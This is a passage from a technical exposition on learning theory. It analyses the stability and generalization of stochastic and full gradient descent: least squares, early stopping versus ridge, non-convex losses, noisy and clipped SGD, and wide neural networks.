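Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2021 for losses that depend on w only through the prediction and have a second derivative of at least γ in the prediction. (For the halved square loss, γ = 1.) They call the condition on the data a bounded Rayleigh quotient. The Rayleigh quotient vᵀCv/‖v‖² is the curvature of the data in the direction v, and it must be at least ξ for every v in the span of the inputs. Since ξ varies from one dataset to the next, the condition limits the average of 1/ξ over datasets. Let L be the steepest slope in the prediction times κ. With a tiny penalty λ‖w‖² added to the loss, the on-average stability of SGD is then at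 most

16L²/(ξγn)

for every T. The condition also covers inputs that fill only a small subspace of a much larger space, because it ignores directions that the inputs do not span.

Their example is inputs with independent standard normal entries, more than 10 features and n ≥ 2d, for which they give ξ = 1/5. That constant is too large when n is near 2d. For large d, the smallest eigenvalue of C is close to (1 − √(d/n))², which is 0.086 at n = 2d and reaches 1/5 at about n = 3.3d. Normal inputs are also unbounded, so they meet the curvature condition but not the theorem's requirement of bounded inputs.

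The bound depends on the number of features, d, through ξ, which is at most κ²/d, so the bound is never below order d/n. With 100 normal features, κ² is roughly 100, and if the residuals are at most 1, the loss is at most 0.5. The bound is then about 3.4 with 1,000 examples, which is vacuous because it exceeds the maximum loss. It falls below 0.5 at about 4,400 examples.

### The price of a tiny penalty

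The theorem allows the penalty to be as small as order 1/n⁴, too small to affect the fit, but it also caps the step size in proportion to the penalty. For the halved square loss with inputs of length at most 1, the cap is α ≤ λ. With n = 1000 and a penalty of (1/n⁴)·½‖w‖², α can be at most λ = 5 × 10⁻¹³.

With steps that small, the model hardly moves. The older convex bound, 2αL²T/n, stays below the theorem's bound until αT exceeds 8/ξ. Since ξ is at most 1 here, this takes at least 1.6 × 10¹³ steps, or 16 billion passes over the data, so the older bound is tighter for any feasible run.

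The cap on α arises because a gradient step adds a term of order α² to the squared distance. Zhang and colleagues use the penalty to cancel this term, so a tiny penalty requires a tiny α. This is unnecessary, because in the formula for a shared step the α² term contains the same factor ⟨x, Δ⟩² as the term that shrinks the distance, so the shrinkage cancels it whenever α ≤ 1/κ². The penalty is then needed only to keep the average over datasets finite when a few of them have almost no curvature.

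Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had already handled least squares without a penalty. They keep the parameters in a ball and use the decreasing step size αₜ = 2/(ξ(t + t₀)), where ξ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of C and t₀ is a constant. The expected distance between the runs after t steps is then of order

1/(ξ√(n(t + t₀))) + 1/(ξn),

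which is 1/(ξn) after one pass. Their proof compares both runs with a run on a third dataset, in which an example with input zero takes the place of the one that differs. An input of zero produces no gradient, so the difference between the third run and either of the others stays within the span of that other run's inputs, where the curvature is at least ξ. To use this step size in practice, one has to know ξ.

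The argument needs only the average loss to be convex, not the individual losses. Lei and Ying apply this to training a classifier to score positive examples above negative ones (AUC maximization), where the loss on one example can curve downwards although the average loss is convex. *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2022) covers noise with occasional very large jumps. The two runs' distributions again differ by order 1/n, with a constant that grows as 1/ξ².

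### Stopping early as a ridge penalty

When ξ is tiny, these bounds are useless, and stability has to come from stopping early. Gradient descent on the full dataset shows exactly how closely this resembles a ridge penalty. Starting from w = 0, it repeats

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α(Cwₜ − Xᵀy/n).

Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue s, the coordinate of w follows its own one-dimensional recursion, independent of the others. Its distance from the least-squares solution shrinks by the factor 1 − αs at each step. After t steps, gradient descent has therefore fitted the fraction

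1 − (1 − αs)ᵗ

of the least-squares coordinate. Ridge regression fits the fraction s/(s + λ). If αts is small, the first fraction is about αts and the second is about s/λ, so they agree when λ = 1/(αt). Both are close to 1 in directions with much more curvature than that. The table compares them for 1,000 steps of size 0.1, for which 1/(αt) = 0.01.

| Curvature s | Fraction fitted by gradient descent | Fraction fitted by ridge, λ = 0.01 |
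|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The sum of the fractions over all directions acts as the effective dimension. When the eigenvalues are 1/k², this sum is about 17 for gradient descent and 15 for ridge regression.

The penalty that would give the parameters wₜ exactly is quadratic, with a strength that depends on the direction. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the strength is s(1 − αs)ᵗ/(1 − (1 − αs)ᵗ) instead of λ. This is close to 1/(αt) in weak directions and decays exponentially with t in strong ones. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this case to test a method for inferring the hidden penalty of a training procedure from its result.

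For very small steps, gradient descent fits between 1 and 1.30 times the fraction that ridge fits, and always leaves a smaller fraction unfitted. The error from noise in the targets is proportional to the square of the fitted fraction, so it is at most 1.30² ≈ 1.69 times that of ridge, while the error from underfitting is no larger than that of ridge. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani obtained this factor in 2019. Their proof for the error on new inputs assumes that the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, because that error weights directions by the population covariance, whose eigenvectors differ from those of C.

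Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, dropped that assumption. They assume that the targets are a linear function plus noise, that the inputs have independent components with light tails after rescaling, and that the signal is not much stronger than the noise. Then for every λ there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's excess risk is at most a constant times ridge's, though the constant can exceed 1.69.

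Ridge can do much worse than gradient descent because it shrinks strong directions too. In the table, it misses 9% of the signal at s = 0.1, where gradient descent misses 0.004%. In one class of problems where the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² and the true weights lie mostly in the strongest directions, the excess risk of gradient descent falls as n^(−0.89), while the excess risk of the best-tuned ridge falls no faster than n^(−0.80).

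The comparison reverses when the true weights have no preferred direction, and ridge with the best λ is optimal. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that ridge can then be nearly efficient where gradient descent with the best stopping time cannot. The factor of 1.69 implies that the gap is modest.

The link also extends beyond least squares. Wu and colleagues cite a result that, on every smooth convex problem, the parameters from gradient descent and from the matching penalized problem differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general way to derive such comparisons for other gradient methods.

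### Small residuals, small disturbances

Most bounds that compare two runs contain L, the largest gradient that a run could meet. A run that fits its data well has much smaller gradients. For the loss ½r² with residual r = ⟨w, x⟩ − y, the gradient is rx, so

‖∇f‖² = ‖x‖²r² = 2‖x‖²f.

The squared gradient norm of the square loss is proportional to the loss. Other non-negative β-smooth losses satisfy the inequality used in the momentum bound, ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2βf, which learning theorists call the self-bounding property. It holds because a gradient step of size 1/β lowers such a loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β), and the loss cannot fall below zero.

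Lei and Ying used it to replace L in the stability of SGD by the training loss. They measure the distance between the parameters of the two runs, averaged over datasets and over the choice of the replaced example. For convex losses and α ≤ 2/β, they bound its mean by

(2√(2β)/n) Σₜ αₜ E[√R_S(wₜ)].

This is the earlier bound (2L/n)Σαₜ with √(2βR_S(wₜ)) in place of L. A second version, the counterpart of the momentum bound for plain SGD, limits the mean squared distance after T steps to

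8e(1 + T/n)(β/n) Σₜ αₜ² E[R_S(wₜ)].

Converting distance into loss does not need L either. If δ is the root-mean-square distance, the loss on the replaced example rises by at most its gradient times the distance, plus a quadratic term. On average, the expected generalization gap is at most

√(2βE[R_S])·δ + βδ²/2,

where R_S is taken at the parameters that the algorithm returns.

In least squares, suppose some w* at distance D from the starting point w = 0 fits every example exactly, so that R(w*) = 0, and let α = 1/β = 1/κ². Each step then reduces the squared distance to w* by at least 2α times the loss on the example it uses. The squared distance starts at D² and cannot fall below zero, so the losses on the examples SGD uses sum to at most κ²D²/2 over the entire run. This bound is the largest loss the zero model could have on a single example.

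Putting this sum into the second bound gives δ² ≤ 8eD²/n after one pass. The averaged parameters then have an expected population risk of at most about 16κ²D²/n. For n = 1000 this is 0.016κ²D², or 3% of the largest possible loss of the zero model. The Lipschitz argument bounds the gap by 2κ²D², four times that largest loss, regardless of n.

For a single pass, the bound is about 32 times larger than it needs to be. Each example is new when SGD uses it, so the sum of losses bounds the population risk of the averaged parameters by κ²D²/(2n). The stability argument also covers later passes, but its bound grows with the number of passes, and after 100 passes over 1,000 examples it exceeds the largest loss of the zero model. If n ≥ d and the inputs span all directions, an exact fit already recovers w*. The bound is useful when there are more features than examples or when some directions have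 almost no curvature, because it depends on neither d nor ξ.

With noise in the targets, the sum of the training losses is not bounded by a constant, and a constant step size lets the disturbances accumulate. In this case, Lei and Ying take α of order 1/√T and T of order n, which gives an excess risk of order 1/√n. If R(w*) is zero or of order 1/n, a constant step size gives an excess risk of order 1/n. A bound that contains the Lipschitz constant gives 1/√n at best, even when R(w*) = 0. Lei and Ying were the first to obtain a 1/n rate for SGD from a stability argument.

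Other losses are even more favourable. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) considers losses such as the logistic loss, whose gradient is at most proportional to a power 1 − δ of the loss, for some δ between 0 and 1/2. (This δ is an exponent, not a distance.) The distance between two runs of gradient descent or SGD is then of order

(αT^δ/n)·(Σₜ R_S(wₜ))^(1−δ).

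With δ = 1/2, this bound has the same form as the one for smooth losses, and with δ = 0 it depends on the number of steps only through the total training loss.

These guarantees are for averages of the parameters over the run, but practitioners usually keep the last ones. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) proved nearly the same rates for the last parameters after one pass, if the step size is of order 1/(β log T). The case α = 1/β is harder because, in least squares with inputs of equal length, a step of this size fits the current example exactly and may undo part of the fit to earlier ones. For this step size and no noise, they proved a rate of 1/√T, improving on the best earlier rate for linear regression, T^(−1/4).

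In October 2026, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* closed most of the remaining gap. For every constant step size α below 2/β, the excess risk of the last parameters is of order 1/(αT) + ασ², up to logarithms, where σ² is the mean squared gradient at w*. By the self-bounding property, σ² is at most 2βR(w*). In November 2026, *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* proved that the 1/n rate holds with high probability when every example has zero loss at w*, under the same assumptions as the result for the mean.

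A small training loss improves stability only if the algorithm's steps shrink with it. Sharpness-aware minimization, a method for finding flat minima, takes each gradient at a point a distance r uphill from the current parameters. The loss at that point may not be small, even when the model fits all its data, so two runs whose datasets differ in one example can keep moving apart. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that the bound on the population risk gains a term of order α²r²T. It also constructs smooth convex problems with an exact fit in which the method's training loss goes to zero but its population risk does not. On the same problems, gradient descent and SGD reach a population risk of order 1/n.

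### More parameters than examples

If d > n, some directions have no curvature, but gradient steps never move the parameters along them. Lei and Ying, and Zhang and colleagues, could therefore both use ξ, the smallest positive eigenvalue of C. This rarely helps. Suppose the n inputs have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. Then every positive eigenvalue of C is 1/n, so ξn = 1 and a bound of order 1/(ξn) does not shrink as n grows. A step on one example moves the parameters only along that example's input, so steps on the other examples cannot undo its effect.

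Stopping early still limits what each example can do. *Towards Understanding Generalization via Decomposing Excess Risk Dynamics* (2021) splits the parameters into what gradient descent would learn from noiseless targets and what it would learn from the noise alone. It applies stability only to the noise part. If the noise never exceeds V and the noise part of the parameters never exceeds B in length, with inputs of length at most 1, the excess risk of that part is, up to logarithms, at most of order

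(αT/n)(V + B)² + (1 + (V + B)²)/√n.

If B stayed fixed, αT could grow almost as fast as n, but B also grows during training. In general, one can guarantee only B ≤ V√(αT), because the decrease in training loss limits how far gradient descent can move the parameters. With B = V√(αT), both terms are small only if αT is well below √n.

Analyzing the eigenvalues of the population covariance gives guarantees for longer training. Xu and colleagues showed that if there are infinitely many features and the eigenvalues fall as 1/k^a for some a > 1, the excess risk of gradient descent goes to zero as long as αT grows without limit but more slowly than n. For such data, the excess risk of the smallest-norm exact fit does not go to zero, as the earlier experiment with 100 examples illustrated.

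Wu and colleagues' bound explains the difference. It has the same form as the bound for ridge, with an effective penalty of

1/(αt) + (sum of the weak eigenvalues)/n.

The second term does not depend on t. The weak parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal, so they add roughly the same number to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ, as a ridge penalty does. If the data meet the condition given earlier for a harmless exact fit, this built-in penalty is enough to limit the error from noise, however long training lasts. With power-law eigenvalues the penalty is too small, and only stopping early limits that error.

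The built-in penalty can also do harm, because its size is not deliberately chosen. Wu and colleagues give an example with one useful direction of variance n^(−0.9) and at least n² other directions that carry no signal and share a total variance of about 1. Gradient descent can lower the training loss by fitting each example through its own weak directions, so it never fully learns the useful direction. Its excess risk is at least of order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time. One pass of SGD uses each example once, and fitting an example through its weak directions does not help with the next one. The excess risk of SGD is of order (log n)/n.

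This advantage appears only at extremely large sample sizes. SGD has to move n^0.45 along the useful direction, and with the theorem's step sizes it covers on average a fraction of about 1 − exp(−n^0.1/(2 ln n)) of that distance. At a million examples, this leaves an excess risk of at least 0.75, compared with 1 for the zero model and about 0.04 for gradient descent run to convergence without noise. SGD overtakes gradient descent at around 10³⁰ examples. Wu and colleagues proved that if the eigenvalues fall quickly and without large jumps, as power laws do, gradient descent stopped at the best time is never worse than one-pass SGD by more than a constant factor.

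## Stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex losses

Unlike the loss in linear regression, the loss of a neural network on one example curves downward in places, and there an SGD step on the same example can push two runs apart. If the loss is β-smooth, the two runs' gradients differ by at most β times the distance between their parameters, so this step, with size α, multiplies that distance by at most 1 + αβ.

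In the recursion for twin runs, this expansive factor replaces the factor q ≤ 1. With a constant step size, the recursion then gives

ε ≤ (2L²/(βn))·((1 + αβ)^T − 1),

which grows exponentially with T. With n = 50,000, α = 0.1 and L = β = 1, the bound exceeds 1 after 107 steps, or 0.2% of the first pass over the data.

### How fast two runs can separate

For some losses the distance does grow exponentially with T. One example is the quadratic loss ½aw² − xw with negative a, for which the exact distance formula, |x − x′|(1 − (1 − αa)^T)/(an), still holds. The table uses α = 0.1, n = 50,000 and |x − x′| = 2.

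| Steps | Distance, a = 0.01 | Distance, a = 0 | Distance, a = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.004 | 0.0069 |
| 5,000 | 0.0040 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 0.04 | 88 |

With a = −0.01, each shared step increases the distance by only 0.1%, but 10,000 such steps, all within a fifth of one pass, increase it 22,000-fold.

The average of 88 comes from a minority of runs, because 82% have not drawn the replaced example by step 10,000 and are still identical to their twins. A run that draws it at the first step ends about 4,400 away from its twin.

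Zhang and colleagues used quadratics of this kind to prove an exponential lower bound for constant step sizes. After more than n steps, ε can be at least about exp(α|a|T/2)/n². With α|a| = 0.001 and n = 50,000, this lower bound exceeds 20 after one pass.

Such large values are possible only because a quadratic that opens downward has no lowest value. SGD on a bounded loss can still be as unstable as the range of the loss allows. Suppose all examples in S have the loss cos w, and S′ replaces one of them with an example whose loss is sin w. Both losses are 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth. SGD starts at w = 0, where the slope of cos w is zero, so the run on S never moves. The run on S′ moves to −0.1 when it first draws the replaced example, and steps on the shared examples then bring it close to the minimum at −π within about 60 steps, where cos w is −1 instead of 1. After one shuffled pass, nearly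 every run on S′ is near this minimum, so ε is close to 2, the full range of the loss.

### The replaced example usually comes late

Hardt and colleagues obtained a useful bound by letting the step size decrease as c/t and using the fact that most runs reach the replaced example late. They call the time before a run reaches it a burn-in period. Their theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1.

Choose some step t₀. The probability that SGD draws the replaced example within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. In those runs, the loss changes by at most 1. In all other runs, the twins are still identical at step t₀, and from then on

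E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 + βc/t)·E[δₜ] + 2cL/(tn).

The last term is the average push from the replaced example at step t. All the later shared steps together enlarge this push by a factor of at most (T/t)^(βc). Adding up the enlarged pushes after t₀ gives an expected distance of at most (2L/(βn))(T/t₀)^(βc), and therefore

ε ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(βn))·(T/t₀)^(βc).

A larger t₀ increases the first term and reduces the second. The best choice is t₀ = (2cL²T^(βc))^(1/(1+βc)), which gives

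ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))·(2cL²)^(1/(1+βc))·T^(βc/(1+βc))/n.

The exponent of T is below 1, so the bound grows more slowly than the number of steps. The table shows the bound's value for n = 50,000, T = 5,000,000 and L = β = 1.

| c | Best t₀ | Bound on ε | Sum of all step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 171 | 0.010 | 8 |
| 1 | 3,162 | 0.13 | 16 |
| 2 | 46,416 | 1.4 | 32 |
| 9 | 1.4 million | 32 | 144 |

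With c = 1, half of the 0.13 comes from the up to 6% chance that SGD draws the example in the first 3,162 steps, and the other half comes from later growth. The bound becomes vacuous when c exceeds about 1.8. With c = 9, the burn-in argument no longer helps because the best t₀ is more than 28 passes, and SGD has almost certainly drawn the example by then.

The theorem's guarantee for c = 1 applies to a version of SGD that may hardly train the model. The step sizes over all 100 passes add up to 16, which SGD with a constant step size of 0.1 reaches after 160 steps. Lei (2023), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, points out that with step sizes of c/t, the available bound on the size of the training gradient falls only as 1/log T, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps T.

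### Can the rate be improved?

Zhang and colleagues published a sharper rate for the same step sizes in 2021. For shuffled passes and T > n, their bound is of order

T^(βc)/n^(1+βc).

They write the step size as a/(βt), so their a is βc here. With c = 1, their constants give 0.004 in the example above, compared with 0.13. If SGD draws examples independently instead, the bound is multiplied by 8 ln n and rises to 0.35. They also proved a lower bound of T^(βc)/(6n^(1+βc)) for βc < 0.1, using a quadratic with curvature −β in one direction. The twin examples move the parameters opposite ways along that direction, and each shared step multiplies the distance by exactly 1 + βc/t.

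The lower bound has the same rate as the new upper bound, but the proof of the upper bound contains an error. The proof averages over the step at which SGD first draws the replaced example. Given that step, the draw is certain, yet the proof still multiplies the example's first effect on the parameters by 1/n.

The cosine example shows that the bound itself fails. With c = 0.5, n = 10,000, T = 1,000,000 and shuffled passes, a run on S′ that first draws the replaced example at step t moves 0.5/t away from the matching run on S. Later steps multiply this distance by about √(T/t) while it is small, so runs that draw the example within about the first 60 steps end at least 1 away from their matching runs. Averaged over all positions in the shuffled list, the loss on the replaced example changes by about 0.016. This exceeds the 2021 bound of 0.002 but is below the 0.038 that the burn-in argument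 gives when adjusted for a loss with range 2.

For other values of c, the same calculation gives a change of order T^(βc/(1+βc))/n, as long as that quantity is small. This matches the 2016 rate, so for steps of c/t nobody can improve that rate by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

### Two valleys

Instability can also arise when the loss is strongly convex nearly everywhere. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu, 2022) gives an example in which the model is a single number w between 0 and 4. Half of all examples have the loss (w − 1)², and the other half have the smaller of (w − 1)² and ½ + ½(w − 3)². This second loss has local minima at w = 1 and w = 3 and a local maximum at w = 2. Each of its two pieces is strongly convex, and it is non-smooth only at w = 2, where its slope jumps from 2 to −1.

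Suppose SGD starts at a random point and uses a step size of 1/3. If S contains only double examples, each run stays on its side of the ridge, so half of the runs end at 1 and half at 3. Let S′ be S with one double example replaced by a simple one. A single step on the simple example takes a run from 4 to 2, from 3 to 1.67, and from anywhere else right of the ridge to its left side. No later step takes it back, so every sufficiently long run on S′ ends at 1. The loss on a simple example is 0 at w = 1 and 4 at w = 3, so the expected loss is 2 after training on S and 0 after training on S′. This difference of 2 does not shrink as n grows.

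The generalization gap in this problem is nevertheless almost zero. A random training set almost always contains a simple example, and then SGD ends at w = 1, where all losses are 0. The training set contains only double examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected gap after long training is 0.875 × 2⁻ⁿ. Uniform stability is a worst case over datasets and therefore includes this unlikely one, whereas on-average stability gives it almost no weight.

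Park and colleagues prove a useful bound for such losses without using stability. Within one piece, each step shrinks distances by a fixed factor, so the final parameters depend almost entirely on the last few steps. A list of the example and piece used in each of the last k steps therefore approximately determines the final parameters. With n training examples and P pieces, there are at most (nP)^k such lists, and the parameters each list gives depend on at most k training examples. The gap for each list is thus close to that of a model fixed in advance, and a union bound covers all the lists.

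In the two-valley problem with n = 50,000, taking k = 25 bounds the gap by about 0.47 with probability 0.95. The largest possible loss is 9. The bound holds for all runs of at least 25 steps.

The bound depends on the number of pieces only through its logarithm, so the method can handle many valleys. But approximating an arbitrary smooth loss with such pieces may require a number of them exponential in the number of parameters d. The bound is then of order √(d/n), the same order that older uniform convergence arguments give.

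### Full gradient descent has no burn-in

Replacing a training example has no effect on SGD until SGD draws that example, whatever the shape of the loss. The probability that this has happened after T steps of the first pass is at most T/n, so the replacement changes a loss between 0 and M by at most MT/n on average. Lei extended this burn-in argument, with a factor of 2 in the bound, to every method whose output depends only on the examples it has drawn, including adaptive methods such as AdaGrad-Norm and Adam. The bound becomes vacuous by the end of the first pass.

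Gradient descent on the full dataset uses all examples in every step, so the replaced example always separates the runs at the first step, although its weight is only 1/n. The same holds for methods that compute a full gradient only occasionally, such as stochastic variance-reduced gradient descent (SVRG), which uses it to reduce the noise in the stochastic steps in between.

Suppose the two-valley problem has 50,000 training examples, of which 16,666 are simple. Their average loss has a shallow right-hand valley at w = 2.00003. Changing one double example into a simple one moves the minimum of the right-hand piece to 1.99999, on the other side of the ridge, so this valley disappears. With a step size of 1/3, gradient descent that starts right of the ridge stays just above 2 on the original data, but on the changed data it crosses the ridge and reaches 1 within 30 steps. The loss on a simple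 example is then about 1 with the original data and 0 with the changed data. Half the starting points lie right of the ridge, so the expected change in loss is 0.5. For 30 steps of SGD, the burn-in argument limits this change to 9 × 30/50,000 = 0.0054.

This comparison favours SGD because 30 steps of full gradient descent use each example 30 times. SGD takes 1.5 million steps to process the same amount of data, and by then it no longer benefits from burn-in.

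Full gradient descent can have a better bound than stochastic gradient descent for the same number of passes. Like the convex bound, the exponential bound at the start of this section also holds for full gradient descent, where each step is one pass over the data. For α = 0.1 and L = β = 1, the bound is 0.55 after 100 passes and exceeds 1 at pass 107.

### Weight decay and clipping

A penalty λ‖w‖² shrinks the parameters by a factor of 1 − 2αλ in each step, which practitioners call weight decay. It pulls twin runs together while downward curvature pushes them apart. Hardt and colleagues showed that a shared step then multiplies the distance by at most

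1 + α(β − 2λ).

The step is contractive only if 2λ exceeds β. The curvature of a β-smooth loss can be as low as −β, so a penalty this strong makes the whole objective strongly convex. With β = 1, contraction requires 2λ > 1, whereas values around 0.0005 are common in training neural networks.

With a weaker penalty, the runs still separate, but more slowly. The bound for steps of c/t then has β − 2λ in place of β. With c = 9 and β = 1, setting 2λ = 0.9 lowers the bound from 32 to 0.29, while setting 2λ = 0.0005 changes it by less than 1%.

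In the two-valley example, a penalty cannot make the double loss convex, because the slope still jumps downward at the ridge. For λ below 1/4, the right-hand valley remains, so the runs can still end in different valleys. A stronger penalty removes that valley but also moves the left-hand minimum from 1 to below 0.8.

Hardt and colleagues also analyzed gradient clipping, which limits the length of each gradient, and dropout, which they treat as randomly setting part of the gradient to zero. Both reduce the push from the replaced example but not the expansion that follows. In the example with constant steps of 0.1, halving the push makes the bound exceed 1 only seven steps later, because the distance grows by 10% per step.

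### Using the curvature at the starting point

The constant β is the largest curvature of the loss anywhere, and SGD may never visit the places with that much curvature. Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent analysis, which Zhang and colleagues restate, therefore bounds the curvature along a run. Kuzborskij and Lampert assume that the matrix of second derivatives changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. The curvature along the run is then at most the curvature at the starting point plus a term proportional to how far the run has moved.

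In the bound for steps of c/t, a constant ζ replaces β. Up to logarithmic factors, ζ is the smaller of β and

E‖∇²f(w₀; z)‖ + ρ(cσ + √(c(R(w₀) − min R))),

where w₀ is the starting point and σ² bounds the variance of the gradients. A start in a flat region with a low population risk therefore gives a better guarantee. This supports transfer learning, where training starts from a model that has already learned a related task.

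The theorem also limits the step size. For T = 5,000,000 and β = 1, c can be at most about 0.004, so the step sizes over all 100 passes add up to at most 0.065. Even if ζ is as large as β, the distance between the runs then grows by a factor of at most T^0.004, or 1.06, so knowing the curvature at the starting point hardly improves the bound.

### Adding noise to every step

Another approach adds random noise to each step. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, describe a run near a ridge between two valleys as sitting on a fence. Without the noise, replacing one training example can shift the ridge slightly and send the run into the other valley. With the noise, the run has some probability of ending in either valley, and a small shift of the ridge changes this probability only slightly.

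They study stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a version of SGD that adds independent normal noise to every parameter in each step. The noise has variance 2ατ, where τ is the temperature. They track the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the probability distributions of two runs' parameters differ, instead of the distance between the parameters themselves. Applying the same function to both runs, such as a shared gradient step, cannot increase the Hellinger distance. This holds whatever the shape of the loss, so the factor 1 + αβ disappears from the analysis.

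Only the replaced example can then make the two distributions differ more. For training with full gradients and infinitely small steps, the squared Hellinger distance grows at a rate of at most L²/(2τn²) per unit of step size. If A is the sum of all step sizes and M the largest loss, this gives

ε ≤ √2·LM√(A/τ)/n.

For noisy SGD, Mou and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, 2LM√(A/τ)/n, provided that α is at most τ ln 2/(4L²). The bound grows only as the square root of the training time, and the loss need not be convex or smooth. For 100 passes over 50,000 examples with α = 0.1 and L = M = 1, it is 0.037 at the lowest temperature that the condition allows, compared with 20 for the convex bound for SGD without noise.

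But at that temperature, whatever α is, the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter is at least 3.4 times the length of the longest possible gradient step. In a network with a million parameters and α = 0.1, the noise moves the parameter vector by about 340 per step, while the gradient moves it by at most 0.1. At lower temperatures, the proof relies on the burn-in argument, which is useful only during the first pass. The bound also covers only the generalization gap, so a model that learns nothing because of the noise still satisfies it.

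They proved a second bound with a PAC-Bayesian argument, which compares the distribution of the learned parameters with a distribution fixed before training. It needs a penalty λ‖w‖² matched to the temperature and the random starting point. Up to constants that depend on the loss, the gap is then at most of order

√((1/(τn)) Σₜ αₜ e^(−λ(A − Aₜ)) E‖gₜ‖²),

where gₜ is the gradient at step t and Aₜ the sum of the step sizes up to that step. This contains the actual gradients instead of their upper limit L, and the influence of early steps fades exponentially. For gradients no longer than L, the bound stays below order L/√(λτn) however long training lasts. The price is a rate of 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the factor 1/τ remains, so low temperatures still give weak guarantees.

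### Gradients with heavy tails

All these bounds for the loss assume, through L or a similar constant, that a single example can move the parameters only a limited distance. In neural networks, some gradients are much larger than the rest, and the gradient variance may be infinite. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) handle this case in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They require only that the p-th moment of the gradient noise is at most σᵖ for some p between 1 and 2, which allows infinite variance when p < 2.

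They bound the gap between the gradients of the population risk and the empirical risk, instead of the gap between the risks themselves. In non-convex training, theory usually guarantees only that an algorithm reaches a point where the training gradient is small, and this gap then limits the gradient on new data. If replacing one example changes the gradient at any test point by at most ε_g in root mean square, then

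E‖∇R(w) − ∇R_S(w)‖ ≤ 4ε_g + C_p σ n^(−(p−1)/p),

where w is the output of the algorithm and C_p lies between 1 and 3. For p = 2, this is the bound that Lei had proved for finite variance. The proof cuts off the noise at a certain length, treats the remaining noise as having finite variance, and chooses the cutoff to balance the two errors. With 50,000 examples, the last term is 0.0045σ for p = 2 and 0.065σ for p = 1.5.

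To keep ε_g small, Chen and colleagues clip every gradient to a maximum length K. Their stability proof uses only burn-in. With probability at least 1 − T/n, SGD never draws the replaced example and the twin runs stay identical. Otherwise, the distance between them is at most twice the longest path that a clipped run can take. For constant steps this gives

ε_g ≤ 2βKαT√(T/n).

The bound has no exponential factor but allows only very short training. They choose T of order n^(1/3), which is about 37 steps for 50,000 examples. The expected population gradient is then of order n^(−1/12) for p = 2 and n^(−1/15) for p = 1.5. Ignoring constants, reducing n^(−1/12) to 0.1 requires 10¹² examples. They also analyze normalized SGD, which uses only the direction of the gradient and so needs no clipping threshold.

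With finite variance and no clipping, Lei obtained a better rate of n^(−1/6) using about n^(2/3) steps. For 50,000 examples, that is about 1,400 steps, still less than 3% of one pass. Lei noted that the standard one-pass analysis gives better guarantees, and left the case of more than n steps as an open problem.

A small population gradient also does not imply a small risk. At the top of the cosine, where the run on S stays, the gradient is zero but the loss is at its maximum.

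## Neural networks that behave almost like linear models

The factor 1 + αβ in the non-convex bounds comes from allowing the loss to curve downward as sharply as it curves upward. The square loss of a very wide neural network curves downward far less, so training resembles linear regression and most of the convex stability argument still applies.

### Why width removes curvature

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output,

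N(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ uₖ φ(⟨wₖ, x⟩),

where wₖ holds the input weights of neuron k, φ is a smooth function such as tanh, and each uₖ stays fixed at 1 or −1. Training changes only the wₖ, which together form the parameter vector w.

The gradient of the output has one piece per neuron, uₖφ′(⟨wₖ, x⟩)x/√m. The squared length of each piece is of order 1/m, so the whole gradient has a length of order 1 at any width m. The second derivatives, however, shrink as the width grows. Mixed second derivatives between the weights of different neurons are zero, so the matrix of second derivatives splits into m blocks, one per neuron. No block has curvature above Pκ²/√m, where P is the largest value of |φ″| (0.77 for tanh) and κ is the length of the longest input. The curvature in any direction is a weighted average over the blocks, so it is also at most Pκ²/√m.

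Wide networks stay nearly linear in training because their curvature over the distance the weights travel vanishes as width grows. A common explanation is that each weight hardly moves, but *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that this is not enough. Each weight moves by about 1/√m, but there are so many weights that the total distance does not shrink with width. To change the output at x from N(x) to y, the weights must travel at least |N(x) − y| divided by the largest gradient length. After a move of length R, the output differs from its linear approximation by at most Pκ²R²/(2√m), which is 0.004 for tanh with κ = R = 1 and m = 10,000 neurons.

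The same holds for deeper networks with a linear output layer. Liu and colleagues also prove that it fails if the output passes through a non-linear function or if one layer is narrow. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that gradient descent follows the linearized network exactly in the limit of infinite width, and they found close agreement in experiments at practical widths.

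For the halved square loss ½(N(x) − y)², the matrix of second derivatives is

ggᵀ + (N(x) − y)·∇²N(x),

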